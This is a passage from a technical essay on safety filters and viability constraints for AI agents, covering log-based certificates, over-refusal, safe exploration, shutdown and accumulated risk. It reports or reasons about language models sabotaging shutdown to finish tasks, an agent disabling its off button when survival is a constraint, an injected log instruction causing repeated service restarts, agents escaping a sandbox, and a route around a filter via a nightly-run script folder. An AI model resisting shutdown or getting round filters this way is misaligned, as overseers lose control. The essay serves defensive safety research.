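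The 1,050 episodes add little evidence of safety beyond the adversary test. Zero accidents in 150 episodes puts an upper bound of about 2% on each controller's risk, and zero in 1,050 puts one of about 0.3% on the average. The filter had already withstood an adversary that chose the worst permitted action at every step, so a harmful episode would have pointed to an error in the software or the abstraction. The episodes are better evidence of usefulness, although the models are small and old. A stronger agent might find actions outside the catalogue, which the certificate doesn't cover.

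### Checking whether the facts are sufficient

The assumption most likely to fail is that a handful of facts captures everything relevant in a transcript. In Grigorev's accident, whether `terraform destroy` was harmless depended on which state file was in place. If the engineers had left that fact out of the abstract state, the same action in the same abstract state would have been safe on some days and disastrous on others. The filter would probably still have blocked the command every time if they had listed the loss of production data among its possible outcomes. If they had assumed that the command could only remove duplicates, the certificate would have been worthless.

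Baheri and Wei offer a partial check. For each state-action pair with enough data, they test whether the next state also depends on the state before the current one. If it does, the facts used to describe the state are incomplete. They found no such dependence in any of 160 pairs on the grid or 15 in the sandbox. When they removed the fact about confirmation, they found it in four of the seven pairs they could test.

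The check doesn't cover pairs that the agent never visited, which is where the sandbox's hazards were. It can also miss influences from further back. Looking at the previous action as well as the previous state divides the data into smaller groups. On the grid this left no pair with enough data to test, and in the sandbox with the missing fact it cut the number of alarms from four to two. Baheri and Wei conclude that the check can refute a choice of facts but can't certify one. They also warn that engineers who revise the facts after seeing the results need fresh logs for the certificate.

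A small hidden dependence can be expensive. If the odds for a pair can vary with the earlier transcript by a distance of up to η, the ceiling may have to rise by as much as

T × η / 2.

For a ten-step task with an allowance of one percentage point, η must be at most 0.002. In the sandbox, chance alone could produce distances of up to about 0.20, so the check could not have detected a dependence anywhere near that small. This is not a problem where the filter has closed every listed route to harm, because then the odds don't matter.

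People can also change the odds. In the sandbox, each request for confirmation succeeds with a fixed probability of one half, but a human approver may behave differently over time or with a more persuasive model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users still supervise the agent, and they interrupt it more often than new users do. But a certificate based on last year's approvals may rely on checks that the user no longer makes.

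Some facts are also hard to establish. Ray gives the example of an email assistant that must not send personal data to unapproved recipients. A program can check the recipient against a list, but only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can decide whether the text contains personal data. If the judge is wrong, the filter looks up the wrong row of its table, and the certificate doesn't account for that error.

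### How much data a small risk requires

The sandbox's ceiling of zero was possible because the agent could do its job without taking any action that might cause harm. Many jobs require such actions. For example, any payment an agent sends might go to the wrong account. The filter then has to permit an action whose list includes harm, and only data can show that the risk is small.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the log contains no accidents. The ceiling for one use is then β/2. To bring it down to p, the log needs

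n = ln(2R/δ) / (2p²)

results. The denominator contains p squared, so a ceiling ten times lower needs a hundred times as much data. An exact binomial bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, works like the 3/n rule for accident-free visits. When it has to hold for R pairs at once, it needs only about ln(2R/δ)/p results. With R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Ceiling on harm per use | Results needed with the radius β | Results needed with the exact bound |
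|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41,000 | 830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 million | 8,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 8.3 million |

The gap is so large because the radius doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, note that with two outcomes the radius amounts to Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, and that the exact interval is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already use the exact interval in their filters. One advantage of Baheri and Wei's radius is that it still bounds the average probability when the probability varies from visit to visit, whereas the exact interval requires it to stay the same.

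Even 8.3 million results are enough only if none of them is an accident. An action with a true risk of one in a million would produce such a record only once in 4,000 attempts. For an even chance of a clean record, the true risk has to be below about one in 12 million, far below the certified ceiling. The ceiling also applies to a single use, and the risk adds up within a task and over many tasks.

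For comparison, Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers, and about 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, it would take about a billion tool calls to collect 8.3 million irreversible ones, and the certificate would require them all to be the same action in the same abstract state. Adding facts makes this harder. An agent with 20 facts and 50 actions has more than 50 million state-action pairs, and any pair that misses its quota counts as maximally uncertain.

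A company can pool the logs of all its models, since the certificate assumes that the environment responds to them all in the same way. But it can pool logs from before and after a software update only if the update left the odds unchanged, and collecting millions of results may take years. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem for language-model agents how a guarantee should weaken as the deployed system drifts from the one that produced the data.

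## What the constraint costs in capability

A filter can stop an agent from finishing a job because the job requires leaving the viability kernel, because the filter mistakes safe actions for dangerous ones, or because nobody yet knows that the necessary actions are safe.

Suppose the car in the lane is 100 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and has to reach the wall as soon as possible. If it may hit the wall, it takes 5 seconds. If it has to stop there, it can hold its speed for 75 metres and then brake at 8 m/s², which takes 6.25 seconds. A filter whose fallback brakes at only 4 m/s² makes it slow down after 50 metres, and the trip takes 7.5 seconds. Any filter that prevents the crash adds at least 1.25 seconds, and the cautious fallback adds another 1.25. The designers may have chosen 4 m/s² only because the car has never braked harder. A familiarity constraint would then also forbid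 a hard stop on an open stretch to test the brakes.

### Goals outside the kernel

An agent that must never fail can't achieve some goals. If losing a customer's records counts as failure, the agent can't carry out a request to erase the only copy. Either the request or the failure set is wrong, and improving the filter won't reveal which.

Hsu and colleagues showed that a least restrictive filter adds nothing to this unavoidable loss of capability. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that learn with the filter in place, and proves that they can still match the best safe policy.

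The agent doesn't need information about the filter, as long as it trains with the filter switched on. The filter then acts as part of the environment, so any learning algorithm that would converge without it still converges. An agent that trained without the filter may keep proposing forbidden actions, which the filter then has to override.

Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive fast laps inside a walled square. Their stricter filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. The car never hit anything during training, and it ended up scoring at least as well as two learners without a filter. But those learners also had reasons to avoid crashes, since one lost all further reward when it crashed and the other had a limit on violations. So the experiment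 doesn't show that a filtered agent would score as well as one that gains by crashing.

The theorem describes performance after training has converged, and it assumes that a least restrictive filter exists. It also requires certain safety, which would force even the cart with a one-in-a-million brake fault to stand still. Requiring certainty can therefore make almost every useful goal impossible to achieve.

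### Over-refusal and what the filter can see

Real filters also block safe actions, often because their input omits the information that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. For example, a filter that received only the text of Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would have to either always allow the command or always block it.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn this into a theorem. They sort an agent's logged actions into groups that look alike to the filter, in both situation and action, and consider filters that make one decision per group. Suppose there are three groups:

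| Group | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 8 |

To stop all ten hazardous actions, the filter has to refuse B and C entirely, which also refuses 10 of the 100 safe actions. If missing a few hazards is acceptable, it can refuse only C, which refuses two safe actions and lets two of the ten hazardous ones through.

The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a group with at least one hazard, here 10%. If group j holds aⱼ safe and bⱼ hazardous actions,

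overlap = (sum of aⱼ over groups with bⱼ > 0) ÷ (sum of aⱼ over all groups).

By the theorem, any such filter must refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it accepts no logged hazard. This is because it must refuse every group that contains a logged hazard, including the safe actions in that group. A filter that refuses only those groups reaches the minimum.

The bound depends on how finely one groups the actions. If every logged action were in its own group, the overlap would be zero, but the filter would have learned nothing about new actions. The overlap is therefore most useful for comparing different inputs when the grouping is equally fine.

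Mootz and colleagues made such a comparison in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block is placed at random, and only the camera image shows its position. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and if it rejects them, the ball brakes. An action counts as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or during the braking that would follow, so the label takes into account whether the fallback could still prevent a collision.

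The planner uses a world model that compresses what the ball's sensors and the camera record into 192 numbers. One filter reads those numbers. Another reads the numbers from a second world model, which the researchers trained to predict hazards as well. The last has its own encoder, which they trained on the hazard labels alone and which keeps only 20 numbers. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards:

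| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained on hazards too | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Full state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

With the world model's own numbers, nearly every safe action was in the same group as a hazard, and the filter kept the planner from reaching most goals. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the filter prevented most collisions. The goals column leaves out the 41 of 150 runs in which the block stood between the ball and the goal, because no filter could have helped in those runs.

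The world model's representation had left out the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The separate encoder's filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

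Missing information also made the filter less safe. The filter on the world model accepted about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those that the block caused. The overall rate was still on target because most hazards came from the walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position.

The filter given the full state refused more safe actions than the one with the separate encoder, so some over-refusal comes from how well a filter has learned to use its input. The comparison between encoders is slightly uneven because, in the runs with the planner, the separate encoder was paired with a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. These results all come from one maze and one world model.

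Over-refusal grows as designers tolerate fewer missed hazards:

| Hazards the filter may accept | Safe actions refused, world model | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The choice of encoder makes no difference at the most lenient setting, but at the strictest it determines whether the agent can use a third of its safe actions or nearly three quarters. If a failure would be catastrophic, designers would want the filter to miss far fewer than one hazard in 500, but calibrating it to miss one in a million takes about a million recorded hazards. The guarantee also assumes that new hazards resemble those in the log, which came from random pushes. A planner chooses its pushes for a purpose, so the hazards it encounters may be different.

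For software agents, the equivalent of a better encoder is better information about what each action can do. In the file-system test, the certified filter had better information than the count threshold, so it forbade only 4.2% of state-action pairs, while the count threshold forbade 80.2%.

### Exploring without getting stuck

A filter may also block a safe action because nobody has tried it. An agent confined to familiar actions may never collect the evidence that would justify loosening the filter. Researchers in *safe exploration* study how an agent can learn about its surroundings without doing something irreversible.

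Staying viable does not guarantee that an agent can keep learning. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground, where gravity gets stronger further down. At the lowest viable height, only one thruster setting prevents a crash, and the ship can never climb again. It can stay there safely forever, but it will learn nothing more because it would crash if it tried any other setting.

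Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore define safety as being able to return. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random moment. Its exploration policy is safe at level δ if

probability that the agent can get home after the recall ≥ δ.

The agent needs one plan for returning that works often enough across all the worlds it considers possible. If every possible map has a way back but each map has a different one, the trip is not safe, because the agent wouldn't know which to take. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

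They simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes that it could not climb. They measured what it learned by the drop in the entropy of its map, a standard measure of uncertainty:

| Required chance of return | Drop in the map's entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon drove into a crater and got stuck, so even the rover with the strictest limit learned more than twice as much. Among the cautious rovers, the one with the loosest limit learned nearly five times as much as the one with the strictest. These figures seem to come from one run each. The stricter condition overstates the danger, so the true risk at the 70% setting was probably below 30%. Still, few people would accept a risk close to that for a production database. A requirement of 100%, however,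 left the rover with no permissible way to explore.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, ask how much an agent can ever learn if it starts in a small safe area and must not visit an unsafe state. They let it enter a new state only if it can infer that the state is safe, get there through safe states and get back through safe states. The inference relies on smoothness, the assumption that safety changes only gradually from one state to its neighbours. A state counts as safe if some state already in the safe area satisfies

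safety margin there − measurement error − L × distance ≥ 0,

where L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 25 degrees, the slope changes by at most 1 degree per metre, and its measurements are accurate to 1 degree. Where it finds a slope of 20 degrees, it can treat all ground within 4 metres as safe. It drives there, measures again and extends the area further.

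Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability and after a finite number of measurements, their method finds the largest area that any algorithm could have certified as safe from the same start with the same accuracy. In a simulation on Martian terrain, a rover using the method explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck, and a version that ignored slopes tried an unsafe move at the edge of a crater. To reach that coverage, the researchers used narrower safety margins than their theorem requires, because the full margins made the rover very cautious.

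The rover may still be able to certify much less terrain than is actually safe. A pass with a slope of 24.5 degrees is safe, but its half-degree margin is smaller than the measurement error, so the rover will never cross it or reach the ground beyond it, however safe that ground is.

Software makes the smoothness assumption hard to justify. The paths `./data` and `/data` differ by one character, but deleting the first may remove a scratch folder, while deleting the second may remove a company's records. An agent that has safely deleted the first has learned almost nothing about whether it is safe to delete the second.

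### How much exploration a constraint needs

Without a model or a smoothness assumption, the agent has to find the boundary of safety by trial and error. Heim and colleagues had a simulated spaceship and a simulated running robot learn this way. For each state, they estimate how many of its actions are viable. This number shrinks towards the edge of the kernel, which gives some warning. The spaceship still failed in 8% of its 250 trials, and the robot in 8% of its 500. If each trial were a command to a live database and each failure destroyed one, the spaceship's 250 trials would have destroyed 20 databases.

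Most of the robot's failures occurred along one edge of the viable set where safety ends abruptly. Along the smoother edges, it found the boundary with few failures or none. The proof that the estimate converges also requires the agent to start by treating too many actions as viable. If it starts by ruling out a safe action, it may never correct the mistake. But this optimism leads to failures, so the researchers recommend the method only where failures are "costly but not critical".

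An agent with a fixed way of working needs to learn much less. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers a filter that replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. This filter only has to classify correctly the viable action nearest to the one the agent proposes, and the *critical set*, which contains the unviable actions that are at least as close to the proposed action. When the car is 30 metres from the wall and its driver wants to hold 20 m/s, the nearest viable action is braking at about 3.8 m/s². The car would behave the same even if the filter wrongly forbade braking at 6 m/s² or wrongly permitted flooring the accelerator.

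In one experiment, a simulated spaceship with a simple controller learned its constraint from 196 samples and four failures. The constraint left out 43% of the viable set, but the resulting actions differed from the ideal ones by an average of only 2% of the thrusters' range. When the controller instead proposed actions at random, every unviable action was critical, and the learner had to recover almost the whole viable set.

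So a rough filter may reduce capability very little on a routine job. An open-ended agent is closer to the random controller, because across many different jobs it will choose actions throughout the viable set. Massiani and colleagues also note that the critical set moves when the policy changes. A filter that worked well for one model may permit the dangerous actions its successor tends to choose.

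### Filters that adjust to evidence

Several methods from 2026 change the filter's caution as data come in. Eisele and colleagues start with a small set of recorded data and repeat three steps:

1. Train a model of the environment that also estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is.
2. Inside the model, train a filter to avoid both failures and uncertain predictions, with a small penalty for being restrictive.
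3. Let the agent practise in the real environment behind the filter, and add what happens to the data.

As the data grow, the model's predictions become certain for more states, and the filter allows more. In one test, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal far from anything in its initial data. It reached the goal after several rounds, with at most one failure in each of ten complete training runs. The approach cut failures by a factor of at least 100 compared with other learning methods, both on this task and on a simulated walking robot.

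A similar learner with no safety mechanism still scored consistently higher on both tasks. Under the constraint, the walking robot also stopped improving early. Eisele and colleagues take this plateau as a sign that their method has trouble extending the certain region when the state has many variables. The robot's state had 17, and an agent's working environment has far more.

Other methods become stricter when something seems wrong. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method that estimates a range for the safety value of each proposed action and switches to the fallback if the range suggests danger. In simulations, it led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but it provides only a soft guarantee.

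That range can stay narrow when the filter's world model is consistently wrong. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. The method of Huriot and colleagues didn't react in time, because it checks the learned safety value against predictions from the same faulty model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's filter, which detects disagreement between networks, also missed the change, because the networks were all wrong in the same way. The paper's own filter evaluates each action by the worst state within the range of recently observed prediction errors, and it steered the car clear of an obstacle.

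The same paper shows that an agent can get less done when it treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous. A simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, while the researchers disturbed its world model in various ways. The filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. The filter based on observed errors had the highest success rate, because it allowed unfamiliar states as long as the world model's predictions about them stayed accurate. It also left more runs unfinished when the researchers added the disturbances. The paper argues that an unfinished run is better than a broken vase, because the arm can still resume the task.

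Letting open-ended agents try unfamiliar things until their predictions fail is a promising idea, but it works only if prediction errors appear before the harm does. The slippery car had several steps to detect that it was moving too fast, but an agent that wrongly predicts the effect of a deletion may discover its mistake only after the data are gone.

### Research and novel engineering

In research, the valuable states are the ones nobody has visited. A familiarity constraint forbids them, and a strict one can leave an agent idle, like the hopper that stood still. The viability kernel doesn't exclude states for being unfamiliar, so how much capability it sacrifices depends on whether anyone can establish that an unfamiliar state is viable before visiting it.

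Under returnability, an agent doesn't have to know what an experiment will do if it knows how to undo every result the experiment could have. For example, a coding agent can try an untested storage engine on a copy of the database, because it can undo any result by deleting the copy. The agent has to do the extra work of making and isolating the copy, and the experiment can't test anything the copy fails to reproduce. Much of mathematics and software research could run this way with little loss of capability, because a failed proof or a crashed test program harms nobody.

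Experiments in the physical world are harder. An agent that designs new chemical compounds could proceed like the Mars rover, making small changes to known compounds and measuring each result. This works as long as similar compounds have similar hazards, but it keeps the agent away from compounds very different from known ones. Such caution may well prevent the discoveries that people wanted the agent to make.

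A single risky experiment may also be acceptable when repeated ones would not be. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a policy that occasionally takes a risky action meets the required level of safety, while one that keeps repeating a risky action is sure to end in failure. Because the two policies share some states and actions, no list of permitted actions can allow one policy and rule out the other. A filter could do so if it tracked how much risk the agent had already taken. A laboratory could then set a fixed limit on the agent's total risk and let the agent use it on the experiments it expects to learn most from.

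A budget of this kind makes no sense for an experiment whose worst outcome is unacceptable even once, such as releasing a modified organism. Evidence that the experiment is safe then has to come from elsewhere, for example from a contained trial, a simulation or a person the agent asks for help.

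## Whose safety, which failures and for how long

Engineers computing a viability kernel for a car usually know what counts as a failure, that a parked car is harmless and that the brakes will work tomorrow much as they do today, but the equivalent facts are in doubt for an open-ended agent.

### Failures that are hard to define

A collision depends only on where things are, so a program can check for it. Manipulation is harder to detect because it depends on how a situation came about. Suppose a customer ends a conversation convinced that she needs the more expensive insurance policy. The agent may have given her accurate information or hidden the cheaper policy, and she believes the same thing either way. A filter could distinguish these cases only if its state included the conversation and somebody had decided which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

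Loss of human control is also difficult to define as a failure, because it may happen long before anyone tries to stop or correct the agent. People have lost control once nothing they could still do would stop or correct it. Working out whether this has happened is a viability problem in which people choose the actions and the target is a stopped or corrected agent. The failure set is every state outside that target's capture basin.

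Designers can instead list cruder conditions that a program can check, for example that the agent holds an administrator's password, has edited its own logs or runs on a machine that its operator can't turn off. This works better for loss of control than for manipulation, because an agent rarely needs to edit its logs to do its job but can hardly give advice without changing what people believe.

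Another approach lets users specify the failure set while the agent is running. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot filter that takes as input an image of what the robot must avoid. Networks turn this image and the robot's current view into lists of numbers, and the safety margin measures how much the two lists differ. During training, different images from the robot's data serve as the forbidden one, so a single network learns a safety value for many failure sets.

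In simulation, a car had to avoid the position shown in an image. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, the flexible filter's fallback policy kept the car safe 92.4% of the time. A filter trained for one fixed position achieved 90.8% on that position, so the flexibility did not measurably reduce safety. On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, the flexible filter also recognised a forbidden region between two others, which none of three fixed filters could do.

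An image doesn't show which of its features make it a failure. A photograph of spilled coffee could mean "keep liquids off the table" or "don't use this cup". Agrawal and colleagues decided which features mattered in advance, by training a network to treat images as similar when the car or the chocolates were in nearby places. Without that network, the car's safe rate fell to 83.6%. They also assume that the world model saw the forbidden image in training.

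A sentence can be more specific. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests constraints such as "avoid the wine bottle". In one task, a simulated arm moves a block to a goal past a milk box, a bottle and a book, and the sentence names one or two of them as forbidden. The results over 50 scenes were:

| What the filter sees | Reached the goal | Hit a forbidden object |
|---|---|---|
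| No filter | 100% | 76% |
| True positions | 60% | 46% |
| Camera images | 40% | 46% |

The filter did respond to the sentence. When the arm's controller headed straight for an object, the arm touched the object in 26% of runs if the sentence named it and in 74% if it didn't. For objects that weren't in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the sentence made little difference.

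Training also needs a way to detect when the robot has broken the rule. The researchers used exact distances from the simulator, because none of the eleven vision-language models they tested was reliable enough. The best recognised only 56.4% of failures, and two recognised none. Newer models may recognise failures in photographs more reliably. Even so, both methods only let a user choose among failures of a kind the designers had already defined, such as touching an object or entering a region, so a rule like "don't manipulate me" would need a new definition.

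### When the agent's own survival counts

For Ashby, a viable organism was a living one, and some work on artificial agents keeps that meaning. Tsiokos, for example, uses the size of the viability kernel to measure whether an agent can maintain its own existence. That may be a good way to study what an agent is, but it would be dangerous as a rule of caution.

Suppose designers put "the agent is switched off" in the failure set, perhaps because the agent monitors patients and has to keep running. A person who might press the off button is then a disturbance, like rain on a car's brakes. One press of a working button causes failure, so a state with a working button can be viable only if the agent can disable the button before anyone presses it, and in that case the viable action is to disable it.

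The usual argument that agents will resist shutdown is weaker than this. It starts from the idea that staying on helps with almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that agents may have many goals, and that staying on can help with one and harm another, so the conclusion depends on assumptions about all the goals and their weights. This objection doesn't apply if staying on is a hard constraint, because no other goal can outweigh it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes agents that preserve themselves as a means from agents that treat self-preservation as an end. By imposing the constraint, designers would make self-preservation an end.

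*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises another objection that still applies. An agent that prefers to continue can resist being shut down only if it also has actions that can interfere with the shutdown.

The obvious remedy is to take shutdown out of the failure set and treat it as a safe stop, so that the constraint gives the agent no reason to prevent it. Designers can go further and add to the failure set every state in which the agent has ignored an order to stop. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) cites a proof that an ordinary scale of rewards can't make disobeying a shutdown command always wrong, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. The command needs strict priority over everything else, which a hard constraint provides.

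However, the agent's task may still give it a reason to avoid being stopped. An agent rewarded for finishing a report does better if nobody interrupts it. Even if it would obey any stop order, it could keep people from giving one, for instance by hiding bad news. Perez describes experiments in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, but the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios. Designers would therefore have to forbid both tampering with the button and misleading the people who decide whether to press it, which brings back the problem of defining manipulation.

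The shutdown button can at least be put out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that the surrounding system controls and that work outside the agent's reasoning. The mechanism should also check who is giving the order. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's.

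### When stopping does harm

The certificate built from an agent's logs and the non-empty kernel of the Agent Viability Framework both depend on the agent always being able to stop. Perez's history of stopping machines shows that stopping is often dangerous. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

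A machine can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, in line with railway instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

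The parked train was in the constraint set, and someone could still have saved the town by setting more hand brakes, but nobody was there to do it. A halted agent can't act either, so its stop is safe only if its final state is in the invariance kernel, where nothing more has to be done to keep it safe. Software can fail this test too, since a halted agent, as Perez notes, leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

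A data migration illustrates the viability kernel. Suppose an agent moves a company's orders to a new database in six steps. The old database is complete at stage 0, and the new one is complete at stage 6. At stages 1 to 5, each database holds only part of the data, and a halt would lose orders. At each step, the agent can move forward one stage, move back one stage or wait.

If nobody could interrupt the agent, all seven stages would be viable, because it could always finish. Now suppose an operator may order a stop at any time, and the agent then has m steps before it loses power. A stage is viable only if a safe stopping point is at most m steps away:

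| Steps allowed after a stop order | Viable stages | Viable stages if stage 3 is also a safe stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6 | 0, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 5, 6 | All |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | All |
| 3 | All | All |

With fewer than three steps and no stopping point in the middle, the kernel has a gap, and an agent at stage 0 can never complete the migration. A better filter wouldn't help, because the job requires passing through states where a stop would do harm. The designers can instead change the job by making both databases consistent at stage 3, and then one step is enough.

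A filter that doesn't account for stop orders would let the agent reach stage 3 unprepared. If an order arrived, obeying it would cause a failure that ignoring it would avoid, so the agent would again have a reason to resist shutdown. An agent that wanted to keep running could even stay in the middle stages, where stopping it would cause a failure. To prevent this, the rule has to forbid every state from which the agent can't stop safely within m steps, and people have to choose m.

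Someone else can also clean up after the agent. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. If the database host can undo a half-finished migration, the agent can stop safely at any stage.

### Risk over many tasks

The viability kernel is defined by staying safe for ever, which is too much to ask of an agent that runs a small risk in every task. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems subject to random disturbances within known bounds. It proves that some starting state has a nonzero chance of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The theorem applies to an agent with a fixed policy if the system meets its technical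 conditions.

If there is no such region, failure is eventually certain from every state, however small the risk per step. For example, an agent that makes enough untested changes to a live database will destroy data.

Wu and colleagues use the theorem to split the problem into two steps. They first compute such a region, then use samples of the disturbances to bound the chance of reaching it safely within a limited time. For an agent with a single job, reaching the region could mean finishing the job and coming to a safe stop.

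A company that keeps giving its agent new jobs has to decide how much risk to accept and over what period. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) adapts the viability kernel to probabilities for such cases. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives a simple form for the limit:

probability of a collision by time T ≤ ρ₀ + δT.

Here ρ₀ is a fixed allowance, for example for one task, and δ is the rate at which the allowance grows with time.

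Suppose a company accepts a 1% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 tasks. If every task carries the same independent risk p, then

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99,

so p can be at most about one in a million. The log-based certificate's sandbox test allowed a risk of 5% per task, which would permit about 500 disasters over the same 10,000 tasks. If the company runs 10,000 tasks every day and wants the 1% to last a year, each task can carry a risk of less than three in a billion.

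Renewing the budget every year doesn't make the agent safe for ever either. At 1% a year, the chance of a disaster within a century is 63%. To keep the total chance below 1% for all time, the company would have to shrink the budget each year, for example from 0.5% in the first year to 0.25% in the second and about 0.001% in the tenth, and the agent would have to become more cautious each time. In practice, a budget that lasts until people can replace the agent with a safer one is probably enough.

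Dividing the budget evenly also assumes that tasks don't build on each other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines evidence that an agent can't complete a dangerous task with several milestones, and argues that how fast the risk grows depends on what a failed attempt erases. Suppose the task has five milestones, and each attempt at a milestone has a 10% chance of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has at most about a 1% chance of completing all five within 1,000 attempts. If it keeps its progress, it needs 50 attempts on average. An agent that saves notes or passwords between tasks is closer to the second case.

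A filter can track some kinds of accumulated risk directly. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who hides an instruction in a log entry and gets an agent to restart a service over and over. As with the five transfers of $4,800, the agent has permission for each step, but together the restarts keep the service offline. The paper's system enforces limits stated in the user's request, such as a maximum number of emails. It also counts tool calls, actions that change something, and tokens, and it interrupts the agent when a count exceeds the 95th percentile for similar past tasks. On the hardest of four benchmarks, this cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing useful work.

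These counts measure activity, not the probability of harm. Deleting a database counts as one action, the same as renaming a file. The system also multiplies a threshold for unusual activity by 1.5 each time it interrupts the agent, so after six interruptions the threshold is more than 11 times its original value.

### A world that changes

A kernel is only as current as the model used to compute it. Suppose a cloud provider stops keeping the snapshots that made a deletion recoverable. The deletion is no longer viable, but a filter that uses last month's model will still allow it. Designers can recompute the kernel regularly and leave a margin, but they have to learn about the change first.

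Other people may also be trying to defeat the filter. The game-like version of the kernel covers an opponent who adapts, but only within the stated bounds. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. A model of the plant's temperatures and pressures would not have included such an attack.

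The agent itself may find actions that are missing from the model. A filter can reject every command that isn't on its list, so the more serious gap is a listed command with an unlisted effect. For example, an agent may be allowed to write files to a shared folder where another program runs every script each night. The agent can then run any command by saving it there as a script, and the command won't pass through the filter. An agent could come across this route by accident while looking for a way to finish its task, without intending harm. Perez recounts an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and compromised another company's systems.

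A more capable agent may therefore make an existing filter less reliable, even if the agent means no harm. Designers can use the same capability by asking a strong model to search for unlisted effects before deployment. They can also isolate the agent so that its commands have fewer effects to list. Both measures reduce the risk, but a search that finds no more unlisted effects doesn't prove that none are left.

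### Fisheries, climate limits and human institutions

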